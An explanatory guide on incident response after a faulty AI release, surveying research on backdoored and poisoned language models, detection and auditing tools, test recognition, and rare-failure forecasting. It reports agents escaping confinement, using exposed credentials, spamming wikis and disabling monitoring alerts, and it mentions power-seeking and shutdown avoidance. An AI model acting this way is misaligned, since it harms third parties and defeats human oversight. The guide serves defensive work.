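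If staff know the trigger, they can narrow the range by trying it on every version they still have. If release 1 responds, the poison entered by March. They should also try variations, since Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that partial or corrupted versions of a trigger often work. A lack of response is weaker evidence, because the backdoor might also depend on something else in the prompt.

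The hardest case is a base model downloaded from a publisher that shares no training records. If staff also can't tell when the model was compromised, they can't identify any version in the family as the last trusted version. The company can switch to an unrelated model, or keep the current one away from payments and other high-stakes work while it investigates.

### How much poisoned data it takes

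*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a few bad documents can affect a model trained on billions of words. The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The documents taught a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and to behave normally otherwise.

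The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a 13-billion-weight model, those 250 documents made up about one training token in 620,000. Further training of an existing 8-billion-weight model showed the same pattern. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

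A large base model can therefore be unsafe even if the poison was a tiny share of its data. A checkpoint saved 40% of the way through a run would have been trained on about 100 of 250 poisoned documents scattered through the data. That is not a safe limit, because a different behaviour might need fewer documents and staff may not have found all the poison.

The study's main limitation is that the behaviour it planted was gibberish output, which is easy to measure but of little use to most attackers. Souly and colleagues did not test backdoors that make an agent take harmful actions, which might take more examples to plant. They also did not test whether a backdoor in a base model survives the full training that turns the model into a commercial assistant.

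### Whether later training removes it

Every release in the family was trained further after the base model, which might weaken a backdoor. In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that switched a model's output from English to German, then trained the model on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor gradually became less reliable. How quickly it faded depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples, but they compared only three mixtures and so drew no general rule.

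Hubinger and colleagues' *Sleeper Agents* (2024) is the best-known study of hidden behaviour that outlasts safety training. According to *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026), the researchers trained models to be helpful under evaluation but to behave harmfully in a particular context, such as when a certain year appeared in the system prompt. These backdoors survived several standard kinds of safety training, including adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) points out that adversarial training can even teach a model to hide its trigger better.

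Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors deliberately rather than through poisoned pretraining data, so their study shows that such behaviour can persist, but not how often it would arise or survive in practice. They found that larger models were more likely to retain it. Removal methods have since improved. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a specialised form of adversarial training that disturbs a model's internal activity as well as its prompts. In the models tested, this made removal more effective without knowledge of the trigger. An operator could try it on a suspect release, but ordinary safety training between the base model and the release is not good evidence that the release is free of backdoors.

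### Traits passed on through generated data

Developers often train one model on text that another model wrote. Cloud and colleagues' *Subliminal Learning* (2025) reported that this can pass on traits the text never mentions. They gave a "teacher" model a preference for a particular animal and had it write sequences of numbers. After filtering out any reference to the animal, they trained a "student" model on the numbers, and the student came to prefer the same animal.

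The trait transferred when teacher and student started from the same base model, but not when they started from unrelated ones. Cloud and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. If both models began with identical weights, the weight changes from training the student to imitate the teacher tend to make it more like the teacher in general, including in ways unrelated to the text.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, have since shown that a shared starting point is not strictly necessary. They compared students with control students that had learned from an unbiased teacher's numbers:

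| Teacher and student | Students that preferred the animal more than every control did | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer in either direction between a larger OLMo model and a Qwen model, for three animals. This is compatible with the result from Tang and colleagues, who ran many training settings and looked for unusually strong students, which can reveal an effect too small or rare to show up in a few comparisons. Both results support treating close relatives of a suspect model with much more suspicion than unrelated models.

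Reading the training data would not have revealed the problem. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that matched them only in how often each number appeared. These still carried 40% to 92% of the preference in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models.

For the company with three releases, removing release 2's faulty examples does not rule out the fault in release 3 if release 3 was trained on text that release 2 wrote. Staff should also test for more than the original fault, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that student models can pick up traits that are related to the teacher's but not identical. Most of these experiments involve harmless preferences for animals or colours, and many use small models. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work in which backdoors also transferred, but none of this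 research measures how often harmful behaviour spreads this way in commercial training.

### What cryptographers have proved

If hidden behaviour can reach an earlier version, staff need a way to look for it, but a theorem limits how well any such search can work. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company secretly keeps a key that lets it change a few unimportant digits in any application and get the loan approved.

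Call the honestly trained model h and the backdoored one h′. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every test T that a computer can run in a reasonable time, the following difference is negligible:

| P(T flags h′) − P(T flags h) |

In other words, every practical test flags honest and backdoored models about equally often. The researchers proved two versions of this, for testers with different access:

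- **Queries only.** A malicious trainer can add such a backdoor to any classifier by using digital signatures. A tester who can only send inputs cannot feasibly find even one that the original and backdoored models classify differently. The proof assumes that nobody can forge the signatures.
- **Full access.** For two simple kinds of model, a tester who has all the weights and the training data still cannot tell. The trainer runs the normal algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems, including some on which modern cryptography relies, are too hard for any efficient algorithm.

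*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the full-access result to a large class of deeper networks. Its clean and backdoored models are so close statistically that a tester who has only the weights could not reliably tell them apart, even with unlimited computing power.

These theorems prove that undetectable backdoors can exist, so no test can certify every possible model as clean, but the backdoor in a particular incident may still be detectable. The theorems assume a malicious trainer who controls the random numbers or the weights, and someone who slips documents into a training set controls neither. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that backdoors planted by data poisoning would probably be detectable. Their full-access proofs also don't cover large language models.

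*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) makes the difference precise for attackers who control only the labels on training examples, meaning the responses the examples teach. To install a rule such as "misbehave when the input has this property", the attacker needs examples from which the model can learn the rule. A defender with the model's weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker could run the same training and learn the rule too, so the attacker could not install a rule that is too hard for that defender to learn.

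Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion weights. When the secret rule was learnable, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction of it rose together, but both stayed at chance when he made the rule cryptographically hard. The result covers only working out a backdoor's rule from known examples, not discovering that a backdoor exists, and in practice an incident may leave staff with only two or three triggered prompts.

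An operator should therefore ask who could have planted the behaviour. If an outsider could only add data, a search has a reasonable chance of finding it. If a dishonest publisher trained the base model, the theorems are a serious warning that a search may fail. Further training may not help either, since Goldwasser and colleagues showed that their signature-based backdoor can survive it. They suggest having the trainer prove that it ran the agreed algorithm with random numbers it didn't choose, but this takes considerably more work than ordinary training.

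### What detection can find

Several methods can find planted behaviour under certain conditions, which matter after a rollback. Microsoft's scanner looks for a backdoor's trigger and doesn't require information about what the backdoor does. Backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples they were trained on, so the scanner first gets the model to repeat fragments of its training data. It then tests phrases from those fragments as possible triggers. A real trigger usually draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes the response far more predictable.

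*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that finds part of the trigger without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect's and measures how strongly the difference responds to each token in the vocabulary. It then compares each score with the scores from a few clean models made from the same base, because ordinary training also makes some tokens stand out. In one test, where the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens.

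Haselhorst and colleagues train a clean reference model to copy a suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The reference learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour, so the two diverge on prompts near the trigger. Staff then read the prompts with the largest differences.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested a broader search. They gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for one country's interests, and trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

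| Method | Access needed | Planted behaviour found | Clean models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | Weight files | 36 of 41 backdoors with a fixed response | 0 of 13 |
| Khilar's comparison | Weights, a trusted base model and about five clean relatives | 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors | 0 of 6 |
| Haselhorst and colleagues' reference model | Internal activity and a clean reference model | Ranks prompts instead of giving a verdict | Not applicable |
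| Sheshadri and colleagues' investigator with its best tool | Prompts, including raw text outside the chat format | 58.0% of runs | Not measured |

The scanner's detection figures come from *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. The paper also reports that the scanner found a working trigger in most but not all of six models whose triggered response, writing insecure code, was more varied. Microsoft tested models of up to 14 billion weights. The false-alarm figures are based on few models. Even a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would have about a 5% chance of flagging none out of 13.

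Finding a clean related model is especially difficult when the fault may be inherited. Khilar's method examines only what changed after the base model. If the base model already has the backdoor, subtracting its weights removes most of the evidence, so a clean result for release 2 is little evidence that it has no backdoor. The Microsoft scanner avoids this problem because it needs no comparison model. Haselhorst and colleagues' method can use a reference model from a different family, which is unlikely to share the same backdoor. However, they found only weak signs of memorised poison in one of their own backdoored models, so the scanner might miss some backdoors that their method finds.

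Attackers can also adapt to detection tests. When Khilar trained models to hide from his own test, the test found none of the triggers, and the backdoors worked as well as before. His main results come from models with fewer than 500 million weights. Haselhorst and colleagues tried a similar evasion against their method and could not suppress the signal it detects without weakening the backdoor.

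Customers without the weights have to rely on questioning the model. Sheshadri and colleagues' investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation. Its success rate across all tools averaged 22.2% on the models that hid their behaviour best. One tool that pushed models towards honesty made the investigator less successful, partly because the models often admitted to faults they did not have. Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and a stronger investigator might do better.

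In Marks and colleagues' *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden objective without knowing in advance what they were looking for. The objective was to get high scores from the system used to train it. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single model.

Detection becomes easier once staff know the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that internal features in models of two sizes separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. Suppressing some of these features stopped the unwanted behaviour, but others that responded to the trigger did not control the behaviour. An operator could use such features to watch for attacks on an old version that it can't yet replace.

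### When the cause is ordinary

None of the incidents in the earlier sections involved a planted backdoor. The causes were routing errors, compiler bugs, bad prompts, a poorly chosen training score and agents with too much access. Souly and colleagues note that they did not demonstrate a complete poisoning attack that survives realistic training. A fair objection is that searching for hidden triggers after every bad release would waste time that staff need to investigate more likely causes.

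Arithmetic supports the objection. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 models involved in incidents have a backdoor, and a scanner finds 88% of backdoors and wrongly flags 5% of clean models. It will flag about 9 backdoored models and 50 clean ones, so only about 15% of the models it flags will have a backdoor. About one in 800 of the models it passes will also have one. But if other evidence suggests that half of the models are backdoored, about 11% of those that pass will have a backdoor. A clean scan is therefore less reassuring when there was more reason to suspect the model beforehand.

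Rollback is usually sufficient when staff have traced the fault to something that changed between the two versions. The best evidence is a controlled comparison, in which staff run the inputs from the incident several times on both versions, then add only the suspect change to the earlier version and check that the fault appears. There should also be no similar complaints or log entries from before the change. OpenAI's GPT-4o rollback met much of this standard, because the company connected the model's flattery with training changes that the previous version did not have.

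Earlier versions can also share behaviour that no attacker caused. OpenAI's research model learned during training to communicate through the package service, and related checkpoints could have learned to do the same. If the cause lies in training data or a scoring system, staff need to check whether earlier versions used it too, as they would with poisoned data.

Some findings should make staff doubt a rollback even if the service looks normal afterwards. The most direct is that the earlier version misbehaves on the same inputs. Staff should also have doubts if the fault depends on an odd phrase, if an intruder could have reached the training data before the earlier version was made, or if no change between the versions can explain the fault. The company can still run the earlier version temporarily, but a person should approve invoices until the company has traced the training history or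 replaced the model with an unrelated one.

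## Testing whether the harm has stopped

After a rollback, an operator still has to check whether the intended version is running, whether the cause is gone and whether the harm has stopped. Suppose the payroll company has replaced its November release with the October version and removed everything it could find that the November release left behind. Employees' bank details have stopped changing without permission. This may be because the fault is gone, or because nobody has repeated the request that triggered it.

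### Six checks in order

Staff can do the quick checks first, because the later ones mean little if an earlier one fails.

| Check | Question it helps answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm the running version | Is the intended version running? | Whether that version is sound |
| 2. Replay the failed inputs on both versions | Is the cause gone? | Faults that other inputs set off |
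| 3. Test variations of those inputs | Is the cause gone? | Inputs nobody thought of |
| 4. Search the logs for earlier cases | Is the cause gone, and who else did it harm? | Events nobody logged |
| 5. Watch live traffic | Has the harm stopped? | Rare failures, and failures that look normal |
| 6. Search for effects on third parties | Has the harm stopped? | Effects that nobody outside has noticed |

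Staff first compare the digest of the weights on each server with the release record, because any test that reaches a server still running the November release would measure the wrong model. A customer who can't see the servers can instead use a statistical test to compare the model's answers with a saved set.

Next, staff replay the requests that led to the unauthorised changes. They should use an isolated copy of the service with a dummy database, so that a repeat of the fault doesn't alter anyone's bank details. They should run each request several times, because the model's answers vary from run to run. Suppose the November release makes an unauthorised change in 6 of 20 runs and October's version makes none in 20. A version that failed 30% of the time would have less than a one in 1,000 chance of passing all 20 runs, so October's version is almost certainly better.

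The replay should include the November release as well as October's version. If the November release also passes all 20 runs, the replay has not recreated the conditions of the incident, perhaps because the test copy lacks a planted document or a note in the assistant's memory. In that case, October's clean result is no evidence that the cause is gone.

For the third check, staff reword the requests, translate them, and move the suspicious instruction from an email to an attached file. They should also test the model on ordinary work. Meghnagi and colleagues recommend a permanent set of adversarial and functional tests, because a repair such as a stricter system prompt can change seemingly unrelated behaviour.

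If the log search shows that the assistant also changed bank details without permission in September, the November release can't be the only cause, and October's version is suspect too. The logs need an identifier that links the steps of one task, because an attack can pass through several agents and each event can look harmless on its own. Some logs may never have existed. Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* explains that, for eligible customers who choose Zero Data Retention, OpenAI does not keep prompts or answers after processing a request, apart from some flagged images. Those customers have to search their own logs.

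Missing logs are one reason to list everything the compromised sessions could have reached, as well as what they are known to have reached. The list covers the documents the assistant could retrieve, the tools it could use and the other systems that relied on its output.

While watching live traffic, staff should remember which restrictions are still in force. A read-only assistant can't change bank details, so the absence of changes doesn't show whether the model still tries to make them. Staff can learn more from the attempts the database rejected. Meghnagi and colleagues also suggest looking for a burst of blocked requests followed by one that succeeds, which is a common sign that somebody is working around a filter.

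Staff should track how serious events are as well as how many occur, because serious events can increase while the total stays the same. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the model behind the Hugging Face intrusion, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed roughly constant, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data they weren't meant to share, had risen sharply.

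### What a clean set of tests can rule out

Even a long run of clean tests leaves room for many failures on a busy service. Let p be the chance that a request fails, and suppose n independent tests all pass. The chance of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would still have a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

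p ≈ 3 / n

By the rule of three, if 30,000 tests produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3 in 30,000, or 1 in 10,000. If the service handles five million requests a day, up to 500 failures a day are consistent with that result.

| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 50,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 500 |
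| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 5 |
| 15,000,000 | 1 in 5,000,000 | 1 |

The true number may well be zero. The bound is the highest figure the tests can't rule out, and it holds only if the tests are independent, resemble live traffic and reveal every failure. If staff ran 300 different prompts 100 times each, they have 30,000 results but have sampled only 300 kinds of request, so their bound on the share of requests that can cause a failure is closer to 1 in 100. If the software that marks the answers recognises only 80% of failures, the bound rises to 3.75/n, which allows 625 failures a day instead of 500.

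Live traffic provides far more trials than any test set. If five million requests pass without a failure, and monitoring would have caught every one, the upper bound falls to about three failures a day. But any failures during this trial affect real customers, and few operators could claim that their monitoring catches every subtle fault.

### Why triggers defeat random tests

Suppose instead that October's version contains a backdoor and that one input in ten million includes its trigger. The chance that 30,000 random tests include the trigger is about 30,000 divided by 10,000,000, or 0.3%, so the tests would miss the backdoor about 99.7% of the time even if the trigger always worked. By the rule of three, the company would need about 30 million random tests for a 95% chance of including the trigger at least once.

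The rule still holds, because one failure in ten million is far below the bound of 1 in 10,000. But the bound describes ordinary traffic. An attacker who knows the trigger can send it a thousand times tomorrow, so its past frequency doesn't predict the damage. If staff have reason to suspect a backdoor, they should search for the trigger directly and limit what the model can do in the meantime.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

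A model may refuse a dangerous request almost every time and still have a small chance of answering it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to learn more from each test than a pass or a fail by measuring this chance, which they call the request's elicitation probability. They estimate it by sampling many answers to the same request, or use the model's token probabilities to calculate the probability of one particular harmful answer.

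Much of the risk comes from the few requests with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger set of requests usually includes one with a higher probability. Let Q(n) be the threshold such that only one request in n has an elicitation probability at or above it. Jones and colleagues found that, for large n, a plot of −log(−log Q(n)) against log n is often close to a straight line. They fit a line to the ten highest values in a small test set and extend it to the number of requests expected in deployment.

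In a made-up example, the worst request in 100 gets a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries (10⁻⁴), and the worst in 1,000 gets a harmful answer once in 1,000 tries (10⁻³). The size of the exponent shrinks by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If the line is straight, each further tenfold increase in requests shrinks it by another quarter, to 2.25 and then to about 1.7. The worst request in 100,000 would then get a harmful answer about 2% of the time, although no request in the original test came close to that rate.

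The researchers tested the method on Claude models from 2024, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, their forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their test sizes, from 100 to 1,000 requests, it was that close 72% of the time. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous error because it leads the operator to underestimate the risk. A simpler statistical model's forecasts were too low 72% of the time.

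They also forecast how often different system prompts would lead a model to choose harmful actions, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. However, the forecasts covered answers to multiple-choice questions, and a model may act differently when it has real tools.

The payroll company would benefit most from running the same requests on both versions. If the highest elicitation probabilities are much lower for October's version, the improvement probably extends to requests the company has not tried. Jones and colleagues also suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability in live traffic, which could warn staff that a model is getting close to a failure.

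The forecasts have limited scope. The experiments covered at most a thousandfold increase in requests, but going from 1,000 tests to five million daily requests is a 5,000-fold increase. The researchers also assumed that later requests would resemble the tested ones, but attackers have a strong incentive to make theirs different. The method would probably also miss a backdoor, since a model's answers to requests without the trigger may not indicate how it answers requests that contain it.

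### When the model may recognise the test

Models may recognise a test and behave better in it than they do in deployment. OpenAI has reported that monitors can learn less about GPT-6 Astra's behaviour from its written reasoning (reduced chain-of-thought monitorability). Live monitoring also needs to be checked. Ghaffary (2026) reports in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* that OpenAI's agents weakened an internal monitoring system and switched off some of its alerts.

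If both versions of the assistant recognise a replay of the incident as a test, both may pass it, so clean tests and harmless-looking reasoning are weaker evidence after a rollback than they first appear. Staff can make the assistant less likely to recognise a test by building tests from real requests and keeping the surrounding details realistic. If the assistant attempts forbidden changes in live use but never in tests, the tests are a poor guide to its behaviour and staff should discount the earlier results.

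### OpenAI's search for past harm

After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI began searching its old training and evaluation records for other cases in which its agents had overstepped. The records total about 50 petabytes, according to Zahn in *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*. OpenAI estimates that one person would need about 66 million years to read that much plain text. The search uses about 7,000 of Nvidia's high-end processors and costs more than half a million dollars a day.

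OpenAI works backwards through the records month by month. A broad search picks out possible cases, AI models narrow them down in three passes, and human investigators examine what remains. If a model bypassed an organisation's security controls without authorisation or affected the availability of its services, OpenAI notifies the organisation, and it also does so when in doubt. The cases so far include agents that used exposed credentials, injected commands or posted spam on other people's websites.

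By 26 September 2026, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations, and it gave the same figure at the Australian hearing on 6 October. OpenAI says a notice does not mean an agent saw private information or compromised a system, so the figure is not a count of confirmed breaches. One month into the search, OpenAI had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face intrusion, but it expected to find more cases, some of them months old. The Business Times reported in *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* that OpenAI had earlier said the review would take months.

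A search in several passes can lose real cases. If each of three passes keeps 90% of them and the misses are independent, only about 73% reach the human investigators. An operator can estimate the loss by having people read a random sample of the rejected records. If they read 3,000 and find no real case, then by the rule of three, up to one in 1,000 of the remaining rejected records could still be a real case. A search that rejected 100 million records could therefore have missed up to 100,000 cases.

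People outside the company can find effects that its own staff have missed or not made public. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that a group of researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode.

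Fortune (2026) reports that researchers later traced activity to other sites. Agents made close to 30 edits to a chemistry wiki that a high school teacher had built, leaving links to help each other with tasks. They also requested one news page at Vanderbilt University tens of thousands of times. The requests contained the agents' queries for FBI crime data, so the university's public statistics page displayed the queries along with one user's access key. The key's owner had no obvious reason to look there, and fixing the model would not have removed the key from the page.

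Most operators have far fewer records to search. The payroll company can list every outside address its assistant contacted and every message it sent, then ask the recipients what they received. It should also ask its bank whether any of the false accounts appear in other customers' payments.

### Whether limits on access are enough

An operator might reply that it doesn't need to explain the model if it limits what the model can do. Suppose the payroll database accepts at most 20 changes to bank details a day from the assistant, and holds each one until the employee confirms it by phone. If the average salary payment is $4,000, a day's changes could misdirect no more than $80,000 in the next payroll, even if every confirmation failed. This bound doesn't depend on the model's honesty, its training data or how it responds to a trigger. Staff can also test the limit like ordinary software,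 by requesting a 21st change and checking that the database rejects it.

This is a good argument for restarting a service before anyone has found the cause. But the bound is only as reliable as the software that enforces it. OpenAI's agents, for example, got out through the package service that was part of their confinement. OpenAI now advises against assuming that any single control is fully robust, and recommends several independent controls for each purpose. It also recommends that operators regularly attack these controls with their own AI agents, because an unrelated change to a system can open a gap.

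A limit also covers only the harms its designers anticipated. The assistant could still give an employee bad tax advice, or explain a false change so convincingly that the clerk approves it. Some controls reduce harm without limiting how much can occur. OpenAI's "auto-review", for example, has a second model examine risky tool calls before they run. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of the Hugging Face runs that OpenAI tested. The second model can make mistakes too, so it may miss some dangerous actions.

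### Restoring the service in stages

The payroll company can restore the assistant's powers one at a time and decide beforehand what evidence each step requires.

| Stage | What the assistant may do | Evidence needed before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answer test staff, using a dummy database | Replays and variations pass, and ordinary tests match October's scores |
| 2 | Answer employees, with read-only access | Two weeks without an attempted unauthorised change |
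| 3 | Propose up to 20 changes a day for a clerk to approve | 300 proposals in a row without an unauthorised one |
| 4 | Make up to 20 changes a day, each subject to confirmation by phone | 3,000 changes without a fault before the company raises the limit |

Stages 3 and 4 count changes instead of days because a quiet two weeks may include very few changes. At 20 a day, the 300 proposals in stage 3 take 15 working days and lower the upper bound on the rate of bad changes to 1%. The 3,000 changes in stage 4 take another 150 working days and lower it to 0.1%, which still allows one bad change every 50 working days. A company that finds this too slow can keep the confirmation by phone permanently. A fault at any stage sends the assistant back to the previous stage and restarts the count.

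In July, OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations after closing the routes it knew about, but agents found another within a day. After the second clean-up, it decided separately whether each workload could restart, and set requirements for the environment, network access, prompts, monitoring and review. It did not automatically clear even lower-risk cybersecurity evaluations. In mid-August, a significant number of research workloads were still waiting to meet a tougher security standard, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

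### Closing an incident and reopening it

One named person, whose targets don't depend on restoring the service, should approve closing the incident. For a serious incident, an outsider should also check the evidence, with enough access to find something the operator missed. A letter from US Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI dictated the terms of the outside review of the Hugging Face incident and provided data on only one week of the agents' activity. Such a review can test the operator's account of that week, but it can't establish when the behaviour began or whether it has ended.

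The closing record should include what staff still don't know, because people who read it a year later will otherwise assume that the tests settled everything. The payroll company's might read:

> We are closing the incident that began with the release of 3 November 2026. We have confirmed by digest that October's version has run on all 12 servers since 6 November. The November release repeated the fault in 6 of 20 replays and October's version in none. When we added November's system prompt to October's version, the fault returned, so we believe the prompt caused it. We found no earlier cases in our logs, which go back only to 1 June. Clerks have reviewed 300 proposed changes without finding a fault, so a fault rate of up to 1% remains possible. The limit of 20 changes a day and the confirmation by phone will stay. We will keep the November release and all related logs until the end of 2027.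 Helen Marsh, head of internal audit, approved the closure on 14 December 2026.

The record also needs conditions for reopening the incident, specific enough that a new member of staff could apply them. For this incident, they could include:

- an attempt by the assistant to change bank details without a request
- a similar case from before 3 November
- any use of a credential that the company has revoked
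- a report from the bank or an employee of a payment to one of the false accounts
- a warning from the model's publisher about the weights that October's version uses

If staff never find the cause, they can still close the response once the harm has stopped and the restrictions have held, but they should record that the cause is unknown and set a date for reviewing the restrictions. Otherwise a later team may see a closed incident and a year without complaints and remove the restrictions that were preventing the harm.
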